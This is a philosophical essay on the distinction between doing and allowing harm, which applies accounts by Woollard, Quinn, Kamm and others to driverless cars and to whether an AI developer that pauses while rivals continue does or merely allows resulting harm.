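Alan Donagan proposed a test that makes no reference to what people presuppose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, we imagine that the agent left "the course of nature" alone, perhaps because he was asleep or in a trance. He allowed the harm if it would have happened anyway, and did it otherwise. By this test Bob kills Woollard, since she would have gone on breathing if he had fallen asleep beside his pump.

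Bennett objects with the case of Henry, who is sitting near a button that sets off an alarm. Pressing the button takes a fairly specific movement, but Henry feels a muscle spasm coming on that will jerk his hand against it unless he holds the hand still, which he manages to do. The alarm would have gone off if he had lost control of himself, so on Donagan's test Henry has kept the alarm silent. Bennett thinks Henry has merely refrained from setting it off.

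This example is not decisive, because a man who is straining to control his hand does seem to be doing something. Bennett says much the same about another case, in which dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit and set off a fatal explosion unless Henry moves. If Henry simply sits there, most people think he allows the death. But if he has to "sweat and strain" to keep still, Bennett expects people to say that he brings it about. He suggests that our judgements depend on both Donagan's distinction and his own, and become uncertain when the two conflict.

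The actor is a harder case for Donagan. The performance would still have failed if the actor had been unconscious all evening, so the test implies that he merely allowed the failure. Foot's two kinds of respirator are also a problem, because she saw no moral difference between them but the test does separate them. A doctor who switches off the kind that runs by itself does harm, since the patient would have lived if the doctor had been asleep, while a doctor who doesn't turn on the kind that needs starting every morning merely allows harm.

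For Frances Kamm, too, the baseline for deciding whether someone did or allowed a harm is what would have happened if he had not intervened. She makes an exception for overdetermined harms, which something else would have brought about anyway. She needs the exception because of cases like Sassan's, where a second assassin is ready to shoot. Without it, a murderer would count as merely allowing the death whenever an accomplice was ready to kill the victim.

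Woollard does not use a baseline of this kind, but she requires some link in the chain to depend on what the agent did, and Blair argues that this gives her a similar problem. He imagines that he shoots Smith, but that Jones has rigged the gun to fire by remote control at the same moment if Blair does not pull the trigger. The bullet would leave the barrel whatever Blair did. Woollard told him that a closer description of the sequence would always reveal something that depended on him, such as the pressure of his finger on the trigger. Blair suspects that someone could always design a more elaborate backup to match the closer description.

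Bennett also objected to the moral use of such tests, which may lead people to think that a harm has nothing to do with them if it would have happened without them. Someone who was present and able to prevent the harm has exercised his agency in letting it happen. His conduct is open to criticism in a way it would not be if he had been unconscious or had never existed.

### Whose job it was to water the plants

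Legal theorists have long used normality to pick out causes. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré pointed out that investigators name a dropped cigarette as the cause of a house fire, but not the oxygen the fire also needed, because oxygen is normally present. In a laboratory that keeps oxygen out, however, a leak of oxygen could be the cause. So whether something counts as a cause or a background condition depends on what is normal in that place.

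Sarah McGrath (2005) applied a similar idea to omissions. Suppose someone's houseplants wither because he did not water them. They would also have survived if Jeff Bezos had watered them. On McGrath's view, as *Absence and Abnormality* describes it, an omission causes an outcome only if the outcome depends on it and the missing act would have been a normal way of preventing that outcome. Owners normally water their plants, but it would be very strange for Bezos to do it, so on this view his omission is not a cause.

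McGrath's account is about causation, however, and people can cause harms that they merely allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an owner who neglects his houseplants as allowing them to die, while accepting that in a sense his neglect causes their death. Graeme and the plant owner both omit something that people in their position normally do, and something decays as a result. If the owner only lets his plants die, it is unclear why Graeme does more than let his teeth decay. Departing from the normal course may be enough to make an omission a cause of harm, but not enough to make it a case of doing harm.

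### Usual, expected or required

"Normal" can mean what usually happens, what people expect, or what a norm such as a law, a promise or a moral rule requires. *Absence and Abnormality* distinguishes statistical norms from prescriptive ones, and notes that McGrath allows many kinds of standards to make an absence abnormal. Expectations differ from both kinds of norm, since people may expect something that seldom happens or that nobody is obliged to do.

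Quinn's case of the neighbour's furnace can distinguish these readings, although he designed it for another purpose. The helpful man had always refuelled the furnace but had never promised to. The table shows how the readings apply to this case and two variations.

| What the man has done | Is refuelling usual? | Does the neighbour expect it? | Has he promised it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuelled the furnace, never promised to | Yes | Yes | No |
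| Always refuelled it, but rang that morning to say he was leaving | Yes | No | No |
| Promised to, but forgets so often that the neighbour no longer counts on him | No | No | Yes |

In Quinn's original case, the man lets his neighbour die. If an absence counted as killing whenever it was unusual or disappointed the victim's expectations, the man would have killed him. This seems to favour reading "normal" as "required", since the man had promised nothing. But that reading has trouble with parents, who are required to feed their children, because the Stanford Encyclopedia describes failing to do so as an appalling case of letting die. Foot remarked that a man may murder his child in this way, but she meant that allowing can be as bad as doing.

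Woollard's definition seems closest to reading "normal" as "expected", although the word "reasonably" brings in what people are entitled to expect. She could also say that the neighbour's expectation is not enough, because the presuppositions that matter are those of a whole community, and one person's habits cannot create them. A stranger who heard that an old man had a furnace would not assume that somebody came round to refuel it.

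Sneddon (2021), in *Scottish dentistry and broken promises*, interprets her as relying on the presuppositions of the local community, and thinks the appeal fails. He argues that a negative fact can be fit to be part of a sequence even when it accords with those presuppositions, and that when a negative fact is contrary to them, something else may make it fit. The air pocket on Mars, which only the killer knew about, would support his first claim. Graeme's teeth could support his second, if some other feature of the case explains why Graeme seems to have ruined them.

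### Stolen cars and airless streets

If a community's presuppositions matter, the same behaviour may count as doing harm in one place and allowing it in another. Blair objects that this gives the wrong result where something terrible has become common.

Blair begins with a case from Woollard's book. A woman who is tired of the car thieves in her neighbourhood removes the brake cable from her car. A thief steals it, loses control on a steep hill and dies in the crash. Intuitively, the woman has done harm, supposedly because people take it for granted that cars have brake cables. Now suppose that theft and removing brake cables are both common in the area. The thieves know that any car they take may have no brakes, and think the risk worth taking. The missing cable no longer seems contrary to anything they presuppose, so the woman seems only to have allowed the thief's death. Blair thinks this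 conclusion is a mistake, because she has done exactly what she did in the first case.

His other example is a fuel-air bomb, which sucks the oxygen out of the surrounding air. In this example, armies have used these bombs for years in a brutal war, and nobody is surprised when people suffocate. Someone who detonates another one is connected with the deaths through a lack of oxygen. Because that lack is now expected, he too seems to have merely allowed the deaths. But Blair maintains that the bomber does harm "regardless of the expectations of others".

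Woollard can answer the brake-cable case without relying on presuppositions. *If This Is My Body* discusses a gunman who seems only to remove his own barrier when he pulls the trigger. Woollard replies that the sear, the catch that holds back the spring, also creates the pressure that fires the bullet by holding the spring back, so it is part of the harmful sequence. She therefore amends her account so that the absence of something that belongs to the agent counts as part of the sequence if that thing is also part of what does the harm.

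The thief dies because the woman's car runs away down a hill. If the car and its cable are a single resource, the amendment applies, and she does harm however common it is to remove brake cables. Woollard's reason for the amendment still seems to fit even if the cable, unlike the sear, never helps to create the danger. A requirement not to disable the safety features of one's own dangerous machine is much less intrusive than a requirement to protect people from someone else's.

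This answer does not cover the bomb, because the missing oxygen never belonged to the bomber. Woollard could reply by distinguishing what is unsurprising from what goes without saying. People in the war zone may often hear that someone has suffocated in the street, but a person reporting such a death would still have to mention that a bomb had used up the air, because nobody there assumes that a street has no air. This reply is reasonable for the case as Blair describes it. It would fail if the bombing became so constant that people assumed there was no air outdoors, and it is hard to believe that one more bomb would then merely allow the deaths of anyone still breathing.

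Woollard could also say that the victims have a claim to the air around them. In her sense, which requires less than legal ownership, something belongs to a person if he currently has a privileged status over its use. The air that someone is breathing might belong to him in this way. Her 2008 article similarly suggests that an absence is part of the sequence if the agent removed a barrier that was in use and was not his own. Either approach explains why the bomber kills, and might also explain the death on Mars. But a claim to air looks very much like a claim based on need, and Woollard does not accept that need is enough to establish a claim. She would have to show that the claim rests on the person's existing use of the air.

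Reading "normal" as "required" misclassifies some justified killings. It gives the right result where such bombs are common, because people are still entitled to expect that nobody will suffocate them. But if detonating the bomb was justified, perhaps as the only defence against an invading army, no norm would forbid removing the air. The reading would then imply that the bomber merely allowed the invaders to die, even though people who kill in self-defence still kill. The reading also risks circularity. If an absence counts as part of the harm only when it was wrong to bring it about, the classification cannot help to explain why it was wrong.

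The claim-based reply is the best of these. But if Woollard accepts it, presuppositions explain less than they seemed to in the bedroom case, where the oxygen could count as part of the sequence simply because the sleeper was breathing it. Woollard would still need them to explain the cases of the actor and Graeme, which are less clearly cases of doing harm.

### How disapproval and wording affect the answer

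Experiments give another reason for caution. *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) reports two experiments in which people were more likely to see behaviour as doing, and less likely to see it as allowing, when they thought it morally bad. This is roughly what one would expect if people read "normal" as "required", because conduct would then seem to interfere with the proper course of events only when it broke a rule.

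The effect may instead be a bias, and the experiments do not show that classifications merely express disapproval. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that an agent's intentions affected whether people judged an act wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they classified it as a killing. So people's moral judgements and their classifications can respond to different features of a case. This helps defenders of the doctrine only a little, because the researchers also concluded that the moral judgements did not rest on the classifications.

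An experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggests that wording alone can change the baseline. They asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One plan would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72% preferred the certain plan.

A different group chose between the same two plans, worded differently. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 22% preferred the certain plan and 78% the gamble.

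Kahneman and Tversky argued that people mind a loss more than they mind missing an equal gain. In their example of 600 patients, describing outcomes as lives saved makes 600 deaths the baseline, so every survivor is a gain, while describing them as deaths makes 600 living patients the baseline, so every death is a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains how this could undermine the doctrine of doing and allowing. Killing someone usually looks like imposing a loss, and failing to save him like withholding a gain. If that is the only difference, and rewording can turn one into the other, our intuitions about doing and allowing may not be reliable.

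Kamm replies with a case in which everyone stands to lose. Poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill anyone who is unprotected. A driver is taking five people to hospital for anti-venom, but someone is blocking the road, and the driver will be too late unless he runs that person over. All six are healthy now, so death would be a loss for each of them, yet it still seems wrong to kill one to save five. The preference for avoiding losses therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Kamm adds that the correct baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, however the case is worded.

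In an article based on her doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Camilla Colombo objects, according to the encyclopedia, that Kamm's assurance about the baseline works only for someone who already accepts a particular account of the distinction between doing and allowing. She still thinks intuitions about the distinction may be generally trustworthy, even if wording affects borderline cases. In later work, she treats the distinction as a rule of thumb for identifying when someone is especially responsible for a harm. She considers it reliable in standard cases and less so in cases that are unusual or described in too little detail.

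Kamm's snake case shows that the distinction involves more than gains and losses, but Colombo still seems right about the baseline. Donagan, Kamm and Woollard would not all agree about what counts as leaving things alone, so people cannot correct for misleading wording just by looking up the right baseline. The risk of error is greatest when a case is unfamiliar and people have little to go on besides its description.

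### When the conventions do not exist yet

New technology produces many such cases. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard argues that when a driverless car hurts somebody, existing concepts may not settle whether someone has done harm or allowed it, and that a definite answer may have to wait until people negotiate new conventions.

Driving shows how such conventions might work. Woollard thinks a driver does harm if his car skids towards a pedestrian and he is too frightened to swerve, although he has only failed to act. People treat the car almost as an extension of his body, but they would not treat a rolling log this way. Someone who sees a log rolling towards his enemy, and is glad not to stop it, merely allows the injury. Woollard suggests that the rule about drivers may rest partly on a convention so familiar that nobody notices it.

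Nobody stands in quite the same relation to a driverless car. Its owner may be asleep at home, and its programmers may never have seen it. If such cars are not themselves agents, there may be no single correct view about who, if anyone, does what the car does. A society could settle the matter by treating one of these people as acting through the car, or by treating the car itself as an agent. Woollard thinks this would legitimately extend existing practice, and that the constraint against doing harm would then really apply.

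Conventions may also affect what people are permitted to allow. Geoff Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require this. Woollard leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible, but doubts that demandingness is a good objection if the car is empty, because no passenger would have to risk bodily harm and the programmers have to give the car some response anyway. A society could make it a condition of allowing driverless cars on the road that their makers design them to minimise deaths. Woollard argues that permission to withhold property depends more than permission to withhold one's body on the conditions under which a society lets people own and use things.

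Conventions have limits. Suppose a driverless car is rushing a passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die. Woollard thinks the car must still stop, and that an ethics that let it drive over the pedestrian would be "utterly implausible". Some possible conventions are also worse than others, because they would have bad practical consequences or stretch the idea of action too far.

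Woollard suggests that with driverless cars, people may be negotiating new moral distinctions as well as discovering how the old ones apply. AI companies are also new enough that people may not yet share firm presuppositions about what these companies will do. If so, an argument about the normal course of events may be partly an argument about which conventions to adopt.

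## A careful developer stops alone while less careful rivals continue

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its AI systems. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance group GovAI, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with more limited ones.

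Anthropic gave a "collective action problem" as its reason. It argued that the risk to the public depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused to make its systems safer while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, so the world could end up less safe. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, repeats both points almost word for word. Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

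The argument concerns how much harm a pause would lead to. Someone could accept all of it and still ask whether the developer that stopped would have done the harm or allowed it.

### When Anthropic has promised to delay

In Appendix A of version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor merely adopts a better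 precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Neither commitment covers a careful developer with careless rivals close behind. But Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and in version 3.4 it adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where Appendix A does not require it.

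The definition of "highly capable" became important in November 2026. The term applies, roughly, once AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed this threshold by July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that five days after the review, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. Anthropic was still working out the implications. Even if its own models now qualify, its duty to delay also depends on how close its competitors are and how careful they are.

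That month, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic delayed training a model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

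This delay is far shorter than the pause Anthropic warned about in its policy. But it suggests that a company can stop training a model without giving up safety research, at least for a while. In a long pause, its researchers might fall behind because they would have no up-to-date systems to study.

### A test that nobody invented

The verdicts below on a pause are inferences from what Foot, Quinn, McMahan and Woollard wrote about cases involving nets, rocks and respirators.

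Suppose a careful developer is a few months ahead of a rival. It regularly publishes tests for dangerous faults in AI systems, and the rival adopts them because customers and job applicants have come to expect such tests. Amodei thinks a leading company can influence others in roughly this way. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

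Now the careful developer stops. The rival goes on to build a more capable system and releases it, although nobody has invented a suitable test for it. The system shuts down equipment in a hospital, and a patient dies.

The harm is the patient's death. The sequence that led to it began when the rival trained and released its system, and continued through the fault and the equipment failure. The pause is connected to this sequence only through things that were missing. One is the new test, which the careful developer would have had to invent using its own staff and computers. Another is the pressure the careful developer put on the rival by being ahead, which would have lasted only as long as its lead. We assume here that either would have saved the patient. Whether a lead really protects anyone is a separate question.

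On Woollard's account, the developer probably allows the death. The absence of a test is a negative fact, so it normally counts as a condition, but it could be substantial if it went against what people take for granted. Patients may well take it for granted that somebody has tested the software in a hospital, but they would expect its maker to do that. The missing test therefore seems to be a surprising fact about the rival's conduct, not about the conduct of the developer that had stopped work.

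The absence could also be relatively substantial if the patient owned the missing protection or had a claim to it that did not rest on need. She owned none of the developer's staff time or computers, and no contract, law or promise in the example gave her a claim to them, though a public pledge might. It is less clear who owns a lead, since being ahead is a relation between two companies and not a piece of property. If nobody owns it, it resembles the ownerless rock, and ending it still only allows harm.

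McMahan's test gives the same verdict for different reasons. The developer provided the protection and had to keep working to maintain it, because a company that stops working soon loses its lead. The new test was not yet operative because it did not exist. If a lead could keep protecting people for years without further work, McMahan would have to treat it as a barrier the developer had finished providing, and deliberately ending it would be doing harm.

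Kamm's view also favours classing the developer's stopping as "allowing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she considers two features essential to letting die: the victim loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help at that time, and the alternative would be to interfere with the agent. When the developer stops, the patient loses only the safety that its further work would have given her, and she could have had that safety only if the developer had kept working.

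### Cancelling a run and ceasing to work

Quinn's account suggests that the developer does harm if its lead is a barrier. The developer's staff act when they shut down a training run and cancel contracts for computers, much as someone acts when switching off a respirator. Quinn seems committed to treating every active removal of a barrier as doing harm.

But Quinn's criterion concerns the agent's most direct contribution to the harm, and it is not obvious that shutting down the run is that contribution. For Quinn, one contribution is less direct than another if it helps to explain the harm only by explaining the other. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* illustrates this with a mountain rescuer who drives two injured men to hospital and leaves a third in the path of a boulder. The driving explains the third man's death only because it explains why the rescuer did not free him, so the rescuer's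 most direct contribution is an inaction. Shutting down the run may likewise explain the patient's death only because it explains why the developer never invented the test. If so, Quinn's account also implies that the developer merely allowed her to die.

Quinn's verdict depends on whether the developer's lead is more like a respirator that runs until someone switches it off, or like help that someone has to keep giving. The second comparison seems better, because the developer would also have lost its lead if its staff had stayed at home.

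The accounts differ more clearly when a developer withdraws something already protecting people. The table extends the hospital example, and in every row a scanner would have caught the fault in the rival's system.

| What the careful developer does | Woollard | McMahan | Quinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops research, so nobody ever invents the scanner | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Switches off a free scanning service that its staff were running for the hospital | Allowing | Allowing | Doing |
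| Remotely disables a finished scanner that it had lent to the hospital | Allowing | Doing, unless lending counts as a continuing contribution | Doing |
| Remotely disables a finished scanner that the hospital had bought | Doing | Doing | Doing |

A developer that only stops training more capable models is closest to the first row. If it also closes its safety services or disables tools that others already rely on, it needs to justify that as well as the pause.

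Philosophers who put the removal of barriers in a third category would probably disagree about this developer. On Hanser's view, the developer at most prevents people from being saved, which is morally equivalent to allowing harm because the developer uses only its own resources. On Hall's view, much would depend on what rights the law and other institutions give the public to the developer's work.

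Barry and Øverland would first ask whether an explanation of how the developer was relevant to the death refers to something it did. If the explanation refers to shutting down the run, the developer enabled the death, because no complete causal process leads from the shutdown to the hospital. It would then have to give up more to avoid pausing than if it had merely allowed the death. If the death depends only on work the developer did not do, the developer allowed the death on their view too.

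### Does it matter that the rival chose?

In most barrier cases, the danger comes from gravity, fire or a runaway vehicle, but here it comes from people who could have decided to test their system or hold it back. Even so, the fact that the rival did the harm does not by itself show that the developer didn't also do it.

Another person's free choice does not settle whether someone has done harm. If a bodyguard resigns and a gunman shoots his former client months later, the bodyguard has not killed anyone. But suppose the bodyguard takes the client's own bulletproof vest when he leaves, and the client dies for lack of it. The gunman chose just as freely, yet on Woollard's test the bodyguard has now done harm, because the vest belonged to the victim. The gunman's responsibility also need not reduce the bodyguard's, so both men may be fully to blame.

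Someone else's free choice therefore does not turn doing into allowing, but it does affect what others can fairly demand of the developer. If the careful developer had to keep working whenever its rivals were reckless, the rivals could take away its freedom to stop by taking fewer precautions. On Woollard's view, a duty to keep working would be a normative imposition, and here wrongdoers would be deciding how heavy it was. This is a reason against requiring the developer to continue, though not a conclusive one, since people sometimes have to protect others from wrongdoers at some sacrifice to themselves.

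### Building on because someone else would

Suppose the careful developer keeps building, and a fault in its own system shuts down the hospital's equipment. Its conduct leads to the patient's death without depending on a missing barrier, so on Foot's, Quinn's and Woollard's accounts it has done harm. The case would be less clear if a criminal had used the system to attack the hospital, because the criminal's choice would come between the developer's conduct and the death.

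A developer can do harm without acting at the crucial moment. Quinn describes a rescuer on a train, hurrying to save people from drowning. She sees a person tied to the track and could stop the train, but lets it run because she wants it to take her to the people in the water. Quinn thinks the rescuer kills the person on the track, because the train serves as her agent. A developer that learned of a dangerous fault and left its system running for the revenue would be in much the same position.

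The developer may protest that its rival would have released a system with the same fault. The assassin Sassan, in Howard-Snyder's objection to Bennett's test, could say much the same, since a second assassin, Baxter, was ready to shoot their victim, Victor. Most of the ways Sassan could move would still lead to Victor's death, so the test implies that Sassan merely allows it, though he plainly kills Victor.

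Bennett replied that Sassan may have made a difference to when Victor died. A similar reply could apply to a developer. If its system kills people in March and its rival's would have killed them in April, those people have lost a month of life. But Howard-Snyder adjusts the case so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at the same moment, and Sassan still seems to be a killer. She makes the same point with an SS officer named Franz, who tortures someone to death while a colleague stands ready to do it at the same time and in the same way.

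Woollard thinks tests like Bennett's go wrong because they rely on the "difference assumption", that when an agent does or allows harm, his behaviour must make the difference to whether the harm occurs. In her version of the case, Baxter stands behind a bulletproof shield, so Sassan cannot stop him, and Victor will die whatever Sassan does. Sassan still does harm if he shoots Victor. Philosophers of causation have long accepted that something can cause an event even though a backup would otherwise have caused it.

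She also imagines that Sassan makes a daisy chain and leaves the shooting to Baxter. If he does this in the original case, where he could have shot Baxter instead, he merely allows Victor to die. Similarly, the careful developer may allow a rival to kill the patient if it stops, and may kill her itself if it carries on. These are different even if she would die either way.

The rival's behavior still matters to the careful developer's decision about whether to pause, because it affects how many people a pause would save. If the rival's system would harm far more people than the careful developer's, that may be a strong reason to continue. But the reason has to be strong enough to justify doing harm, just as the jeep driver would need a reason strong enough to justify running someone over.

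### Defences that make building easier to justify

A developer could compare itself to the bystander in Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and she can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think she may turn it, even though she would be killing one person rather than letting five die. Thomson later changed her mind, arguing that someone who would not turn the trolley onto herself is not entitled to turn it onto a stranger.

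Even people who would turn the trolley can reject the comparison. The bystander redirects an existing threat, but a developer that builds another powerful system leaves the rival's system in place and adds a second threat, hoping that this will make the rival more careful.

Another defence concerns risk. Mogensen and MacAskill, among others, have argued that the doctrine of doing and allowing leads to paralysis, because almost anything a person does might cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. Charlotte Franziska Unruh's reply depends on whether the behaviour increases anyone's risk of harm beforehand. A careful developer might borrow that idea to argue that, if its presence makes its rivals safer, everyone may face less total risk than if it stopped, even counting the faults in its own systems.

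But Sassan does not increase Victor's risk either. Suppose he is also a worse shot than Baxter, so that Victor has a one-in-ten chance of surviving if Sassan shoots and none if Baxter does. Victor might even hope that Sassan shoots, and if nothing else could be done for Victor, this might help justify the shot. But if Sassan hits him, Sassan has killed him. In the same way, a lower total risk might justify building a system that kills someone, but it does not show that the developer merely allowed the death.

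The developer would also have to show that the risk is lower for the people its system endangers. Reducing the average risk would not be enough if some people faced more danger so that others could face less. In this respect the doctrine is stricter on a company than the collective action argument, which concerns the risk to the world as a whole.

### A developer that helped to start the race

In the hospital example, the careful developer played no part in the rival's decision to build powerful AI. Leading AI companies may bear some responsibility for their rivals' decisions. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he believes that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy overall. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others to pursue it too. Nolan reports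 that some safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic accuse it of pushing the industry closer to using AI models to build ever more capable successors.

If these critics are right, the developer may be connected to the patient's death in two ways. Years ago it helped create the danger, and now it has stopped doing something that would have held the danger back. The earlier conduct might count as doing harm if, for instance, the rival built its system on a technique the careful developer released. If the developer only made the business look more profitable, its influence depended entirely on the rival's decision, and it would be harder to say that the developer did the harm.

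Nathan Hanna's discussion of a poisoner bears on such cases. This morning she put a lethal dose in a teapot that one person drinks from every afternoon, and she can still warn him. Hanna argues that if she says nothing, her silence is not itself a killing, but she allows her earlier act to become one.

Hanna thinks this is worse than merely allowing harm but not as bad as doing it. If the poisoner can either warn her victim or save five strangers from drowning, she must warn the victim, although people who are merely rescuers should usually save five rather than one. But she may not drive over an unconscious stranger on a narrow mountain path, even if that is the only way to deliver the warning and five people are about to drink from the pot.

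Both judgements bear on a developer that helped to start the race. The first suggests that it has a stronger duty than an ordinary bystander to reduce the danger from its rivals, so it cannot just stop and ignore what they do next. The second suggests that this duty does not entitle it to endanger new people. If the only way to restrain the rivals is to build a system that might itself kill someone, the developer is rather like the poisoner on the mountain path, though the risk to any one person may be much smaller. It should first look for ways to help that do not require a more capable system, such as giving away its safety tests or supporting a law that binds everyone.

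The developer's position is not exactly like that of someone who has poisoned a pot of tea. The tea is deadly without any further decision by anyone, whereas a rival can still decide to stop. The developer's earlier work, unlike the poisoning, may also have saved people. Still, someone who has made a danger more likely seems to owe more than someone who merely knows about it.

In Ingmar Persson's spasm case, the danger comes from the agent herself. She feels a spasm coming on in a finger that is resting on a trigger, and unless she suppresses it, the gun will go off and kill Vic. If she lets it happen, she lets herself kill him, though not intentionally. A developer that stopped all its work at once might do something similar. The systems it had already released would keep running with nobody to monitor them or repair their faults. If one of them then killed a patient, the developer could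 not say it had merely stood back from other people's projects. So even a company with good reason to stop training new models usually has to keep looking after its old ones.

Persson uses such cases to question whether the doctrine can explain why our own agency matters so much. The doctrine might give special weight to what we are doing now, but he sees no reason why the present should matter so much. Or it might give special weight to harms we cause over harms others cause, which he thinks has "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence". Some people would make the same complaint about a unilateral pause, since the company avoids killing anyone itself while its rivals kill just as many people, or more.

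The complaint is fair if the company wants only a clean record. But Quinn and Woollard base the constraint on the victim's authority over her own body, so it would hold even if the company cared nothing for its own innocence. Part of Persson's difficulty remains, because the rival's victims have the same authority over their bodies. A defender of the doctrine still has to explain why the company must respect that authority but need not always protect it.

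According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Unruh treats the poisoner and the spasm as examples of a common situation in which people are relevant to a harm in several ways through a complicated causal chain. This happens particularly when their conduct affects future generations. Her example is the decision whether to mitigate climate change caused by our own past emissions. A country that now declines to act is failing to rescue people from a disaster it helped cause, though it is not emitting the same carbon again.

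A leading AI company may be in a similar position. Its early research, its part in encouraging competitors, its released systems and its decision to stop may each be connected with a death in a different way, and they may deserve different verdicts. Someone who criticises the pause may be objecting to what the company did years earlier. That objection could be correct even if the company does no harm by stopping, but it would not mean that the company ought to keep building.

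## A pause that ends if rivals do not follow: does a careful leader protect anyone?

The hospital example assumed that the careful developer's work would have saved the patient. If it would not have, the developer removed no protection by stopping. Anyone who objects that a pause removes a barrier must therefore first show that the barrier existed. In the autumn of 2026, people who worry about AI disasters disagreed sharply about whether it did, mostly in response to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander and a reply by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving.

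### Alexander's plan to save the lead for later

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticised a policy he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". As he defines it, a company that takes the dangers of AI seriously must stop even if it expects others to keep racing, and its employees should resign even if they work on safety. He objects mainly that the policy has no plan for what to do if the race continues.

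Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a worldwide pause, if possible for decades. In his fallback, Plan C, the careful companies stay as far ahead as they can until they are about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They then stop together and "burn the lead" on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A six-month lead gives them six months for this research, and they release their system just before a less careful company would overtake them. Alexander wants them to wait until then to stop because very advanced AI could help with the research. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if a worldwide pause is impossible.

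For Alexander, a lead is mostly a protection held in reserve. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) makes the argument in economic terms. Monitoring and delay are expensive, and companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. He argues that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also thinks it is too early to pause, because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

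Plan C works only if the companies stop when carrying on would be most profitable. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the abilities to build each new level of AI safely, to judge the risk, and to hold back when necessary. A company with a lead loses less by holding back, but it still has to do it. Alexander, in a later reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause.

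The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that Plan C amounts in practice to ordinary racing, because both kinds of racer think they are the good side and must get there first. He asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. This moral objection also raises a factual doubt. If several companies each believe they are the careful one, they will all race to protect the public from one another, and most of them will be wrong about who the protector is.

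### Irving's pause with a way back

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped capability research, which could mean all its large training runs or also its small-scale work on making models more capable. The company defines the pause to suit its existing teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and then works with other companies and countries to strengthen it. Staff move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

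This design answers much of Alexander's complaint, because the company has a plan in case the race continues and gives up only part of its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that a worldwide pause probably won't happen and that extreme versions of stopping could damage Plan C. But he tentatively expects reasonable versions to help even Plan C. He also thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

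Alexander and Irving still disagree about who should move first. Alexander wants the careful companies to agree before any of them stops. Persuading a company to stop if others do seems easier than persuading it to stop regardless, since a conditional promise is less risky for the company. Irving denies that it is always easier. A company that promises to stop if its rivals stop has to decide whether they really have, and the evidence will be ambiguous. He thinks companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence, whereas a company that stops regardless only has to know what it is doing itself.

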